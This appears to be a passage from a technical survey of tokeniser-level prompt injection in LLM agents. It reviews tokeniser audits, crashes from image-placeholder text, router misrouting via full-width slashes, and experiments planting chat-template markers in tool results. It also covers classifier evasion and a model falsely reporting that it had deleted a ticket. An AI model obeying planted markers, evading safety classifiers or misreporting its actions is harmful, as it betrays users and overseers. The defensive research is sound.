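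PyTorch's documentation describes a tokeniser that uses tiktoken and always encodes marker text in its input as ordinary text. Code that builds a prompt with this tokeniser has to insert the real control tokens separately.

### Two audits of popular models

Yang and colleagues started with the 400 most downloaded text-generation repositories on a public model hub. They discarded 120 that had no chat template and 24 whose tokenisers wouldn't load without running the repository's own code, which left 256. To find each model's control tokens, they ran trial conversations through its template and recorded the added tokens that appeared.

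They then put each marker into a user message in several ways, including alone, inside a sentence, repeated, and surrounded by line breaks. All 256 tokenisers failed this test by default, and 145 (56.6 per cent) still failed with `split_special_tokens` on. Markers for tool calls, tool results and reasoning survived most often.

With the setting on, the problem remained in 50 of 59 Qwen tokenisers, 9 of 11 from NVIDIA and 13 of 18 from DeepSeek, but in none of the 16 from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

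Zhan and colleagues also went through a list of popular models, this time on Hugging Face's hub, but continued until they had 400 that met their requirements. They encoded the text of every added token with the setting on and off, and looked for tokens that stayed whole both times. Of these, they kept only markers for tool calls, tool results and reasoning. Each marker also had to be reachable, meaning that its id appeared in the finished prompt when, and only when, a message contained the marker.

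Many of the 400 models had tokenisers that behaved identically, so Zhan and colleagues grouped the models into 67 configurations. Of these, 33 configurations, covering 255 models, left at least one reachable tool or reasoning marker intact. They had between 1 and 19 such markers each, with a median of 4. DeepSeek-V3.1 had 13, GLM-4.5 had 10 and Qwen3 had 6, while Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss had none.

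| | Yang and colleagues | Zhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models sampled | The top 400, of which 256 were usable | The first 400 usable models |
| Markers counted | All control tokens that the template uses | Tool and reasoning markers reachable from a message |
| Exposed with the setting on | 145 of 256 tokenisers (56.6%) | 33 of 67 configurations (49%), covering 255 of 400 models (64%) |

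The percentages differ partly because Yang and colleagues count every repository, so ten models with the same tokeniser count ten times, while Zhan and colleagues count that tokeniser once. Zhan and colleagues' 49 per cent measures how often developers make this design choice, and Yang and colleagues' 64 per cent measures how many popular models inherit it. The second figure is higher because the exposed configurations are more widely copied, with each covering about eight models on average, compared with about four for the others.

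The closest comparison is therefore between 56.6 and 64 per cent. Some difference is still to be expected, because Zhan and colleagues replaced unusable models with less popular ones and counted a narrower set of markers. Neither figure is weighted by how much people use each model. Both audits left out tokenisers that need custom code, and neither covers closed models, whose providers handle tokenisation themselves.

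Zhan and colleagues also tested a serving engine, vLLM 0.11.0, with six markers for turns and tools. All six reached the model as control tokens, whether they appeared in user messages or tool results.

### Mistral's separate control tokens

The AI company Mistral designed its chat format so that control tokens don't have to come from text. Its *Tokenization* explains that the encoder inserts the tokens' ids directly, whereas other formats put special strings around the user's instructions. The encoder can then treat everything in a message as ordinary text, which satisfies Yang and colleagues' condition.

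The second version of Mistral's tokeniser introduced five control tokens for tools. Two mark the beginning and end of the list of available tools, two do the same for tool results, and one, TOOL_CALLS, introduces a call. If the help-desk manual contained the text "[TOOL_CALLS]", Mistral's encoder would turn it into several ordinary tokens, and only the code that assembles the conversation could add the control token.

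The documentation prints whole conversations as strings, with the control tokens written out in brackets, only to illustrate the sequence. These strings are easy to copy wrongly because the second and third versions put a space after some control tokens, while Tekken, a variant of the third version, does not.

The protection comes from the encoder, so a developer who loads a Mistral model in other software can't assume it still applies. When Yang and colleagues tested Mistral's Ministral-3-8B with standard tokenisation, markers typed into a message became control tokens, as they did for every other model tested. All 12 control tokens in the model's template are special, so `split_special_tokens` would at least cover them.

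### Crashes caused by image placeholders

A misread marker can do harm without triggering a tool call. Models that accept images use placeholder tokens to mark where each image belongs in a conversation, and the serving engine later fills those positions with image data. *Token Injection*, presented by Ding, Xu and colleagues at the Black Hat Europe security conference in 2025, showed that typing the placeholder text into a message with no image or video attached could crash several engines.

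In vLLM, the tokeniser converted the text into a real video placeholder. The engine counted the placeholders, processed the message as if it contained a video, and tried to look up the video's dimensions. There was no video, so the list of dimensions had no entry for it and the engine crashed. Ollama, a program for running models locally, also crashed after one request, when it tried to read memory outside the permitted area. NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM crashed after two requests. The first left the engine in a faulty state, and the second crashed the process running on the graphics chip.

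One engine may serve hundreds of users, so a single message could interrupt all of them. The researchers also reported failures on commercial platforms, including Microsoft Azure and Google Vertex AI. They looked for a way to read or alter other users' conversations and found none, but they had no access to the systems' internals.

Their messages were deliberate, but a tutorial on image prompts could contain the same placeholder text. An agent running on a vulnerable engine might have crashed it by accident while summarising such a tutorial.

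The Qwen list marks image and video placeholders as special, so `split_special_tokens` should turn them, but not the tool markers, into ordinary text. Ding and colleagues found that almost no open models turn this setting on, and said that serving frameworks wouldn't start if they did. That fits a basic limitation of the setting, which is that an engine applying it to the whole prompt would also split the placeholders it needs for real images.

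By the time of the talk, vLLM, Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft had fixed the problems reported to them. The researchers listed no response from the teams behind Ollama, TensorRT-LLM and two other engines. The developers of MLX, Apple's machine-learning framework, replied that the behaviour was not a vulnerability.

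## How routers change their decision when text is split differently

A router directs a message before the main model reads it, so small changes to the text can alter where the message goes. A rule-based router looks for prefixes, keywords or patterns. It doesn't need a tokeniser, but it still splits text, often at the first space, to separate a command from its arguments. A learned router, which usually needs a tokeniser, turns the text into numbers and picks the destination with the best score.

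### Commands that begin with a slash

Many chat programs and coding agents route a message by its first character. Google's *CLI Commands* lists a slash, an at sign and an exclamation mark as prefixes for Gemini CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. Slack's *Implementing slash commands* explains that users type commands into the same box as their messages, and Slack sends data to the matching app. Developers who build agents with Anthropic's software kit also use one field for commands and ordinary text, such as "/fix-issue 123 high" and "Hello", two examples from Anthropic's *Slash commands*.

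Some routers can run a tool without involving a model. OpenClaw, an agent that people use through chat apps, lets developers connect a command directly to a tool, according to its *Slash commands* documentation. If the router misread a message as such a command, no model would be there to notice the mistake.

Suppose the help-desk software has a command, /delete, that passes a ticket number straight to delete_ticket. A user pastes a line from the Japanese manual into the chat to have it translated. The line begins with ／delete 4821, written with a full-width slash (U+FF0F) that NFKC converts to an ordinary one.

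| | Router checks the original text | Router checks the text after NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| First character | U+FF0F | U+002F |
| First word | ／delete | /delete |
| Decision | Ordinary message | Delete command |
| Result | The agent translates the line | The tool deletes ticket 4821 |

If the manual's author also typed a full-width space (U+3000) before the number, a router that splits only at ordinary spaces would treat the command and the number as one word. NFKC converts that space to an ordinary one, so after normalisation the router would find a valid command with a valid argument.

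Developers may still want to accept full-width characters, because people who type in Japanese produce them when they mean to give a command. The *Claude Code Changelog* (2026) records that Anthropic's coding agent began accepting the full-width space for ticking checkboxes in February 2026. This deliberate feature is the closest documented parallel to the slash example, which is hypothetical. A router that normalised commands to help people typing in Japanese would also run the command in the manual's example.

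### File paths, comments and signatures

An ordinary slash can cause the same confusion without any normalisation, because file paths on Mac and Linux begin with one. The outcome depends on how the router separates the command name from the rest of the message.

| Rule | "/var/log/tickets.log is empty" | "/delete/old.csv is empty" |
|---|---|---|
| Any message that begins with a slash is a command | Unknown command | Unknown command |
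| A slash and a known name are enough | Ordinary message | Delete command |
| The whole first word must match a known command | Ordinary message | Ordinary message |

Public bug reports mostly involve the broadest rule. In *Fix(command): line/block Comments Incorrectly Parsed as Slash Commands*, the developer lifefloating (2025) reported that Gemini CLI responded with "Unknown command" when people pasted code that began with a JavaScript comment. These comments start with two slashes, and the program checked only whether the text started with one. Parts of the interface had their own copies of this check and coloured the comment like a command. In August 2025, Google merged a fix that excludes text beginning with // or /*. File paths begin with neither, so this change alone would not protect them.

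Slack applies a similarly broad rule. In a question on Atlassian's community forum, Chaudhri (2023) quoted a Slack error message advising users to put a space before the slash if they don't want to run a command. This workaround would fail if a router removed leading spaces before checking for a slash. In *Discord doesn't send messages when using slash before*, a user complained that the chat service Discord sometimes wouldn't send ordinary messages that began with one or two slashes.

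A slash later in a message can also be read as the start of a command. Liden, in *Anything starting with a "/" is treated as a command*, reported that when someone signed a comment "/Erik", Skara, a bot used by the OpenJDK software project, replied that "erik" was an unknown command. The bot had apparently converted the name to lower case, which means more signatures could match a real command. The project has since fixed the problem.

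Developers and users also disagree about which messages should count as commands. In *Slash commands again being interpreted mid text*, a Cursor user complained in March 2026 that an update had brought back a fault in which a slash in the middle of a message triggered the command feature. Someone replied that it was natural to use commands there. OpenClaw deliberately supports this for a few commands. In an example on its *Slash commands* page, "hey /status" produces a status report and the rest of the message goes to the model. OpenClaw restricts this feature to approved senders, and the commands it covers only display information.

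An agent's interface can also treat a recalled prompt as the start of a command. OpenAI's coding agent Codex lets users recall earlier prompts. *Agent IDE*, a modified copy of Codex, includes a fix for a bug that could open the command menu when a user recalled a prompt beginning with a slash, even if its first word was not a command.

None of these reports describes a destructive action. Most of the messages contained no valid command name, so the software produced an error or opened a menu. The risk is higher for a router whose commands are common words, such as "delete" or "close", and take effect immediately.

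### How a different split changes a learned router's score

A learned router normally processes a message in three steps:

1. A tokeniser turns the text into ids, and the router looks up a vector for each one.
2. A neural network combines these vectors into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the whole message.
3. The router calculates a score for each destination from the embedding, and may require the best score to pass a threshold.

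If the tokeniser splits a word differently, the router looks up different vectors, which can change the message's score. Most such changes are probably harmless because the score stays on the same side of the threshold. If the score is near the threshold, however, the change can move it to the other side and alter the router's decision.

This example uses invented numbers and a much simpler router, which gives each token a weight and adds up the weights. It converts the total, z, into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), and sends the message to the deletion tool if the score is at least 0.7. The user asks, "How do I undelete a ticket?" All words except "undelete" and "ticket" have a weight of zero.

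| | "undelete" stays whole | "undelete" splits in two |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | undelete | un, delete |
| Their weights | −1.5 | −0.3 and +1.2 |
| Weight of "ticket" | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Total | −0.9 | +1.5 |
| Score | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| Destination | Help-desk agent | Deletion tool |

A new tokeniser could split "undelete" after "un", and so could a user who types a hyphen there. A neural network can learn that "un" reverses the meaning of "delete", but only if its training data contained similar splits.

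### What tests of routers have found

Most published tests involve routers that choose which language model answers a question, not which tool runs. These tests also change the text itself, by adding typos or rewording it, so they don't isolate the effect of the tokeniser.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Without Embeddings*, built a router that runs without a tokeniser. An LLM wrote 128 regular expressions (text-matching patterns) to measure features such as punctuation and capital letters, and a small learned model used the results to choose a destination. Averaged over four benchmarks, the router scored 76.43 per cent, compared with 76.41 per cent for the best router with a neural text encoder. On misspelled or reworded questions, its score fell to 75.62 per cent, a drop similar to that of a router built on a small Qwen model, which has a tokeniser. Changes in how the text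 is split may therefore not explain most of the loss.

The routers may have changed their decisions often despite the small drop in score, because Lu and colleagues scored each choice by how well the chosen model answered. If a typo sent a question to another model that also answered correctly, the score stayed the same. Choosing the wrong tool could be much more serious, because an agent might delete a ticket it was meant to read.

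*When is Routing Meaningful?* (Huot, Kaisers and Lapata, 2026) measured whether routers sent a question to the same model after it was altered in five ways, ranging from typos and spacing changes to irrelevant extra text. Nearest-neighbour routers, which compare a new question's embedding with those of stored examples, were most accurate but also least stable when the available models were specialists. Routers that prompted an LLM to choose remained stable under every kind of alteration. A help-desk system resembles the specialist setting because its tools do very different things.

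*RouterArena* (2025), a platform for comparing routers, includes a robustness test with 420 questions. GPT-4o rewrote the questions under instructions to make "extremely strong and highly disruptive" changes and to push the limits of their meaning. A router might have good reason to treat some of the rewritten questions differently, so the test is a poor guide to the effect of one stray character.

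Intent classifiers, which sort requests into categories such as booking a flight or playing a song, are closer to tool routers. *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling* (2021) identifies tokenisation as a key reason for their errors on noisy text, because they could not connect unfamiliar word pieces with the right intent. Training on artificial misspellings helped with natural misspellings but not with unusual capitals, which needed their own training examples. These classifiers are older and smaller than current LLMs, so the results may not apply to a router that prompts an LLM.

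### Evidence from other models and classifiers

The TokSuite models isolate the tokeniser's effect better than the router studies do, because they differ only in their tokenisers. They shared starting values wherever their vocabularies overlapped, and each had about a billion parameters, not counting its token vectors.

Altıntaş and colleagues started with 40 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, and translated them into five languages. Native speakers then altered the questions as real users might, for example by making typos or using a foreign keyboard. The benchmark has about 5,000 items, including smaller sets on mathematics and science. The researchers calculated what share of its original accuracy each model lost. A model that fell from 80 to 60 per cent correct would have a drop of 0.25.

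The average drop was 0.24, but it ranged from 0.17 to 0.27 depending on the tokeniser. The model with TokenMonster, a tokeniser with only 32,000 entries and English training data, had the smallest drop, although it was also less accurate on the original questions. The researchers suspect the drop was smaller because TokenMonster limits the number of ways it can split the same word. Many other tokenisers, for example, use different tokens for "hello" with and without a space in front.

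Typos and similar noise caused a drop of 0.15 in English and 0.21 in the other languages. Unusual Unicode styling caused the largest drop, 0.53 on average. The drop was only 0.11 for the model with the XGLM tokeniser, which applies NFKC normalisation.

Larger models weren't much more robust. Three versions of one model, with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, had drops of 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22. *Brittlebench* (2026) also found that typos and spacing changes lowered accuracy by several points, even in the largest models it tested. Both studies measured answers to questions, and an LLM that answers a hard question less accurately may still route it correctly. That would be consistent with Huot and colleagues' tests, in which prompted routers were stable.

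Security research shows more directly that a classifier's label can depend on its tokeniser. *TokenBreak* (Schulz, Yeung and Evans, 2025) tested nine classifiers, three each for detecting prompt injection, spam and toxic language. The three classifiers for each task used different types of tokeniser: BPE, WordPiece (which takes the longest matching piece from the left) and Unigram (which picks the most probable split of the whole word). Schulz, Yeung and Evans then searched for small changes that would make a classifier miss text it had correctly flagged. The table gives the percentage of flagged texts for which they succeeded.

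| Task | WordPiece | BPE | Unigram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 11.90 | 2.09 | 0 |
| Spam | 78.93 | 4.28 | 0 |
| Toxic language | 76.05 | 25.26 | 0 |

The classifiers also differed in architecture and training, so this comparison alone can't show that the tokeniser was responsible. In a more convincing second experiment, Schulz and colleagues kept the WordPiece classifiers but had a Unigram tokeniser split the text first. The success rate fell from 76.05 to 22.93 per cent for toxic language and from 78.93 to 29.74 per cent for spam.

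However, Unigram tokenisers can also be affected. In *Tokenization Confusion*, a post for the security company SpecterOps, Chester (2025) studied Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a prompt-injection classifier with a Unigram tokeniser. Its normaliser applies NFKC and removes spaces, so the tokeniser can put word boundaries in the wrong place. For example, it split "and refuse" into "andre" and "fuse". The classifier still labelled that prompt correctly, but other wordings that produced misleading splits changed its label.

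Both studies used text written to deceive and tested classifiers that are not routers. They support the inference that a learned router's decision can depend on its tokeniser, but their success rates are weak evidence of how often an ordinary message would go to the wrong tool.

### Fallback rules and thresholds

A fallback rule determines what a router does when it finds no clear match. Claude Tag, which lets people address Claude in a shared workspace, uses a strict rule. Anthropic says that a message that mentions Claude and then contains only "!restart" is a command, but adding more words makes it an ordinary prompt. Asking why "!restart" isn't working therefore won't trigger the command. Under a similar rule, the help-desk software would not run /delete 4821 if someone pasted a line from the manual explaining it, even after NFKC normalisation.

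Passing unmatched text to a model is also risky. Gönül, in *codex-cli*, explained that when Codex did this with invalid commands, models responded as if they had carried them out. Gönül's fix shows an error if the message is a single unknown word that begins with a slash. A file path sent by itself would also produce this error, which is a minor inconvenience. But a misspelled command with an argument, such as "/delte 4821", is two words, so it would still reach the model, which might falsely report that it had deleted the ticket.

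A learned router can use an abstention threshold, the minimum score it needs to choose a route. Below it, the router falls back on a safe option, such as asking the user a question or using an agent that can only read tickets. The threshold can be higher for destructive tools. In the invented example, a threshold of 0.9 for deletion would have stopped the message that scored 0.82. It would also stop some genuine requests, so users would have to confirm more often.

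A confidence threshold can't catch a router's high-confidence errors. In one of Chester's tests, Prompt Guard 2 rated a malicious prompt 99 per cent likely to be safe. A router could assign similarly high confidence to the wrong tool, so a command that deletes something should still go through a guard, even if the router would otherwise send it directly to the tool.

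## How models respond to marker text in a document

When the help-desk agent reads the English manual, the markers around the sample call can reach the model either as control tokens or as ordinary tokens that spell the same characters. A developer can keep control tokens out of a document without changing its text, but can't remove the visible markers without damaging the text. Almost all the evidence on how models respond to markers comes from attacks, in which the planted text contains an instruction.

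### Attacks that copy the chat template

A model is much more likely to follow a planted instruction if the attacker wraps it in the model's own chat template, as Chang, Jun and Lee showed in *ChatInject* (2026). They used two standard benchmarks. InjecAgent gives a model a user's request and a tool result containing a planted instruction, then checks whether the model calls the attacker's tool. AgentDojo runs complete tasks over several turns and checks whether the agent carries out the planted task. Across six open models, the template raised the average attack success rate from 15.13 to 45.90 per cent on InjecAgent and from 5.18 to 32.05 per cent on AgentDojo.

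The effect of marker text varied widely between models. On InjecAgent, it raised the attack success rate from 0 to 57.3 per cent against GLM-4.5, but only from 16.5 to 17.7 per cent against Grok-2. Chang and colleagues attribute the small change to the weak separators between roles in Grok-2's template. Markers from another model's template could also work, as those from Google's Gemma 3 raised success against Grok-3, a closed model, from 2.3 to 50.9 per cent. Text that resembles a marker may therefore have some effect even when it doesn't match the model's own markers, but Grok-3's template is secret, so this result cannot confirm it.

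Wrapping an instruction in a template adds marker text and control tokens at the same time, so these results can't show which of the two the model responds to.

### The same text with different token ids

Zhan and colleagues separated the effect of the marker text from the effect of its tokens by giving models token ids directly, so that two prompts could decode to identical text but contain different tokens. Splitting the planted markers into ordinary tokens makes a prompt 7 to 33 tokens longer, which might itself change the model's behaviour. As a length control, they also tested prompts that kept the control tokens but split ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result, until these prompts were as long as the ones with split markers.

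| Version | Planted markers | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Control tokens | One control token each | None |
| Length control | One control token each | 7 to 33, from split words |
| Ordinary tokens | Several ordinary tokens each | 7 to 33, from split markers |
| Plain words | None, only the names of the roles | Not matched |

The effect of the control tokens is the gap between the two versions with the same text and the same length:

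Δ = success rate of the length control − success rate with ordinary tokens

Zhan and colleagues took 400 cases from each of InjecAgent's two attack categories, calling a harmful tool and stealing data. An attack counted as successful if the parser found a call to the planted tool in the model's next reply. In at least 97.5 per cent of successes, the model called only that tool, so the planted call replaced the one the user needed. The table gives success rates in per cent and gaps in percentage points.

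| Model | Category | Control tokens | Length control | Ordinary tokens | Plain words | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful tool | 98.2 | 97.8 | 39.7 | 51.6 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Data theft | 99.5 | 99.2 | 49.1 | 53.4 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | Harmful tool | 71.5 | 71.1 | 11.1 | 0.0 | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | Data theft | 92.3 | 92.7 | 27.2 | 8.0 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Harmful tool | 85.0 | 84.8 | 26.2 | 31.1 | 58.6 |
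| Seed-OSS-36B | Data theft | 76.9 | 78.6 | 39.3 | 57.8 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Harmful tool | 84.8 | 83.4 | 75.3 | 20.4 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Data theft | 90.9 | 90.0 | 89.5 | 41.6 | 0.5 |

The length control stayed within 1.7 points of the original attack in every setting, so the extra tokens explain almost none of the gap. On Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and ByteDance's Seed-OSS, most of the attack's success depended on the control tokens. On Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS, markers made of ordinary tokens did worse than plain words.

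Qwen3-8B responded mainly to the visible text. The attack kept most of its strength with ordinary tokens, but capitalising the first letter of each marker then weakened it by 39 points. The gap also depended on the content of the planted text. With two other texts, Qwen3-8B had gaps of about zero and 18.8 points for harmful tools, while Llama-3.1 stayed between 54 and 62. The larger Qwen3-32B had a gap of 18.0 points with the original text, so the figure of 8 points doesn't describe Qwen models in general.

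The gaps were smaller on AgentDojo, at 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B, across 409 pairs of user task and planted task. Attacks often fail on this benchmark even with control tokens, which limits how large a gap can be. For a second set of tasks, Zhan and colleagues added Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS. Attacks succeeded more often with control tokens in all ten combinations of model and subject area, but the difference was statistically significant in every run for only six of them. Llama-3.1 was tested only on banking tasks, where attacks succeeded 22.5 per cent of the time with control tokens and 6.7 per cent with ordinary ones.

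### The effect of reasoning

Qwen3-8B normally writes out its reasoning before it acts. When Zhan and colleagues switched this off, success with ordinary tokens for harmful tools fell from 75.3 to 35.8 per cent, mainly because the model more often made no tool call. Success with control tokens rose slightly, so the gap between the two widened from 8.1 to 49.8 percentage points.

Zhan and colleagues suggest that a control token signals a new turn directly, whereas the model has to infer one from ordinary text, often by reasoning. In this test, reasoning made the model more likely to act on an imitation marker, so it can't be relied on as a safeguard. The gap on Qwen3-32B also widened, from 17.6 to 34.7 points. On GLM-4.5 it changed by only 2 to 4 points, because few attacks with ordinary tokens had succeeded.

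### Why an earlier study found no effect

In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026) split markers into single characters on Qwen3-8B. The probability of the planted tool call fell only from 100.00 to 99.99 per cent, and they concluded that the attack relied on the text's tag-like form, not on special tokens.

Zhan and colleagues reproduced this result with the same measure on their own cases. On Qwen3-8B the probability fell only from 99.998 to 99.860 per cent, yet the same split lowered the share of attacks that produced a planted call by 54 percentage points. In their version of the measure, the model's reply already starts with the opening of a tool call, and the probability covers only which tool name comes next, so a model that would have made no call can still score almost 100 per cent. The measure does register a change on a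 model that starts lower, such as Llama-3.1, where it fell from 95.5 to 55.7 per cent.

Deng and colleagues were still right that the form of the text matters on Qwen3-8B. Removing the brackets from the markers cut the probability to 0.05 per cent. Writing the brackets as HTML codes, as in a web page's source, cut it to 46.29 per cent. A manual page fetched as raw HTML might therefore have less effect than the same page copied from a browser, at least on this model.

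### One vector at the marker

A control token and its ordinary spelling differ in length as well as in ids, so Zhan and colleagues also ran a test that kept the length constant. They left each control token in place and replaced only its vector. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded across 510 harmful-tool cases.

| Vector at the marker's position | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
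| The marker's own | 98.2 | 84.1 |
| Another control token's | 96.1 | 86.9 |
| The most similar ordinary token's | 98.4 | 78.2 |
| The average of the marker's ordinary pieces | 58.4 | 76.9 |
| No replacement, marker split into ordinary tokens | 39.8 | 78.2 |

The attack worked about as well with a different control token, and on Llama-3.1 the vector of an ordinary token also restored the full effect. Zhan and colleagues then replaced each marker in the planted text with an ordinary token that had a similar vector. This attack succeeded 92.2 per cent of the time on Llama-3.1, even though the planted text added no control tokens to the prompt. A document is unlikely to have such tokens in all the right places by chance, but the result shows that some ordinary text can work like a marker without resembling one.

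The preference for control tokens seems to come from the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Zhan and colleagues compared three assistants with their base models, measuring how strongly each model favoured the planted tool over the user's tool. Control tokens made all three assistants favour the planted tool more. Among the base models, only the smallest showed an increase, which was negligible.

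### When the visible text is enough

Yang and colleagues reached a different result with five models, including Llama-3.1-8B. They compared standard tokenisation with their own method, nameless tokenisation, which encodes the same marker text as ordinary tokens. Their tests involved no tools. The system message described only a simple task, such as classifying the sentiment of a text, and the user's message contained a planted instruction to print a code. The attack succeeded if the code appeared in the reply.

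| Planted text | Control tokens (%) | Ordinary tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction without markers | 62.5 | 62.4 |
| Instruction after misspelled markers | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| False user turn | 99.9 | 92.8 |
| False system turn | 46.9 | 68.0 |
| False tool result | 33.1 | 7.4 |

The misspelled markers have the same figure in both versions because they never became control tokens in either. They worked as well as correctly spelled markers made of ordinary tokens, so text that merely resembled a turn boundary was enough. Removing the control tokens from a false user turn made no meaningful difference with a second, differently worded instruction (90.8 against 92.0 per cent).

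The false tool result is the main exception, but there is little evidence for it. Only two of the five models had a template with a tool role, and almost all of the drop came from one of them, Qwen3.8-27B, where success fell from 66.2 to 14.5 per cent. The other, Ministral-3-8B, hardly ever followed the instruction in either version.

Removing the control tokens made the false system turn attack more successful. Yang and colleagues explain that the instruction then stays inside the user's turn. Assistants learn to follow instructions there, so the instruction may have been more effective than if the markers had worked.

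### How the place and the system message change the result

Both experiments included Llama-3.1-8B, which makes their conflicting results easier to compare. Yang and colleagues also repeated their test with one extra sentence in the system message, telling the model to treat the user's message as data and ignore any instructions in it.

| Experiment on Llama-3.1-8B | Control tokens (%) | Ordinary tokens (%) |
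|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues: false user turn in a user's message | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| The same, with the extra sentence | 98.3 | 50.0 |
| Zhan and colleagues: false system turn in a tool result | 98.2 | 39.7 |

In the first row, nothing discourages the model from following the instruction. The instruction succeeded 63.2 per cent of the time even without markers, and imitation markers brought this close to 100, so control tokens could hardly raise it further. In the other two rows, the model has some reason not to obey: in one, the system message forbids it, and in the other, the text arrives in a tool result. Imitation markers are about half as effective or less in these rows, while control tokens still succeed almost every time. This explanation fits the results, but no single test has confirmed it, because the two experiments used different tasks and measured success differently.

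Where the text arrives could also explain why the two experiments disagree about false system turns. In the test by Yang and colleagues, Llama-3.1 followed the instruction in 25.7 per cent of cases with control tokens and 90.9 per cent without them, the opposite of what Zhan and colleagues found. If the model doesn't treat the markers as the start of a system turn, an instruction in a user's message still has the user's authority, which is much greater than that of a tool result.

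The extra sentence had very different effects on the other models. On Ministral-3-8B, a false user turn still succeeded 99.0 per cent of the time with control tokens, but only 23.3 per cent without them. Gemma-4-31B resisted most attacks in either version, with success rates of 8.1 and 2.4 per cent. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b followed nearly all of them in both versions. On Qwen3.8-27B, the control tokens made little difference to a false user turn, but removing them cut the success rate of a false tool result from 53.4 to 0.7 per cent.

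### Imitation markers and closed models

Newer and larger models can also mistake imitation markers for real ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2026) tested recent closed models with text that impersonates the user, which the paper calls role spoofing. The planted text was more elaborate than the block used by Zhan and colleagues. It imitated part of a conversation, including a reply from the model, a new request from the user and another tool call with its result. According to the paper, the markers were ordinary text because the tokeniser splits any special tokens in a tool result, but outsiders can't verify this for a closed model.

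A model may refuse some tasks no matter who asks, so Edelman and colleagues also measured how often each model did the same task when the request really came from the user. The table shows their results for AgentDojo's office tasks.

| Model | Planted as a share of real (%) | Planted request (%) | Real request (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6 | 29.7 | 28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3 | 45.2 | 46.9 |
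| GPT-5.4 | 96.2 | 47.8 | 49.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6 | 61.7 | 66.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9 | 43.2 | 65.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1 | 22.0 | 34.8 |

In a simpler test, where the real and planted tasks came from the same pool of everyday requests, the attack succeeded more than 98 per cent of the time on five of six models and 72.5 per cent of the time on the sixth, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The main AgentDojo test put the planted text into tool results without escaping any characters, which favours the attacker. AgentDojo normally uses YAML, which escapes some characters. With YAML, the attack failed on Claude Opus 5 but still reached 86.6 per cent of the real-request rate on GPT-5.4. With JSON, where quotation marks and line breaks were escaped, it reached about 83 per cent on both models. The format of a tool result can therefore change how a model responds to the text inside it, but escaping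 alone didn't reliably stop the attack.

These results don't contradict the fixed-text experiment. Edelman and colleagues show how effective imitation alone can be when the surrounding text is convincing. Their experiment had no version with real control tokens, so it doesn't show how much those tokens would add on a closed model.

### Writing style as a clue to the speaker

Models also use writing style to infer who is speaking. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) call it "role confusion" when a model treats text as coming from the role it sounds like rather than the role its markers assign. To measure this, they put identical passages of web text inside different role markers and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the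 markers.

Four open models received messages written by real users but placed inside tool markers. The classifier still assigned a probability of 76 to 88 per cent to the user role and never more than 20 per cent to the tool role. The style of a user's message thus produced nearly the same internal signal as real user markers.

This signal also predicted whether an agent would obey a hidden command. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to upload a private file by hiding the same command in web pages, with 212 different ways of introducing it. The agent obeyed 2 per cent of the time when the command registered least strongly as user text, and 70 per cent of the time when it registered most strongly.

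Ye and colleagues conclude that style overrides markers, which seems to conflict with gaps of up to 66 points from control tokens alone. However, they studied real markers around a passage, while Zhan and colleagues studied false markers inside it. Markers and style may also provide different information. Zhan and colleagues found that changing the role named in the false turn from system to user moved the gap by no more than 3 points on Llama-3.1 and Qwen3-8B, but by 25 points on GLM-4.5. On the first two models, the control tokens may mainly indicate that a new turn has begun, and the text's style may then suggest whose turn it is.

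Edelman and colleagues asked models which role had sent a passage, and the results support the idea that models use both its content and the markers around it. Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely wrong when only the content was misleading but often wrong when imitation markers surrounded the passage. GPT-5.4 made more errors with misleading content. The results depended on the wording of the question, so they don't establish a fixed ranking of models.

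Training Qwen3.5-27B to ignore either misleading content or imitations of Qwen's own markers didn't teach it to ignore the other. Before training, the model failed every test of both kinds. After training against misleading content, it answered all the new examples of that kind correctly but still failed every test with imitation markers. Training against imitation markers had the reverse result. A model hardened against ordinary prompt injection could therefore still misread a manual page full of markers.

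### A manual page without an instruction

Every planted text in these experiments contained an instruction to the model, and most also imitated the start of a new turn. The help-desk manual only shows a call to delete_ticket, and its markers indicate a tool call within a turn rather than the start of a user or system turn.

Two tests used markers closer to those in the manual. Zhan and colleagues used only tool markers to build a block that ended the real tool result and began a false one. Control tokens added 9.4 to 19.9 points to the block's success on the four models they tested, but it was much less effective than a false system turn. Chang and colleagues put a sentence about using a tool between genuine tool-call markers and added it to their usual attack. On AgentDojo, this raised success on four of five models, for example from 20.3 to 36.0 per cent on GLM-4.5. Tool-call markers can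 thus influence a model when an instruction accompanies them. Neither test measured their effect around a sample call that nobody has asked the model to run.

A more detailed manual would resemble the attacks more closely, even if its author meant no harm. For example, the page might print a complete example conversation in which a user writes "Please delete ticket 4821", the assistant makes the call and the tool confirms the deletion. The model would then see a request in a user's style followed by text in the form of a real exchange, which are the two clues that Edelman and colleagues combined. A page with only the call should be safer.

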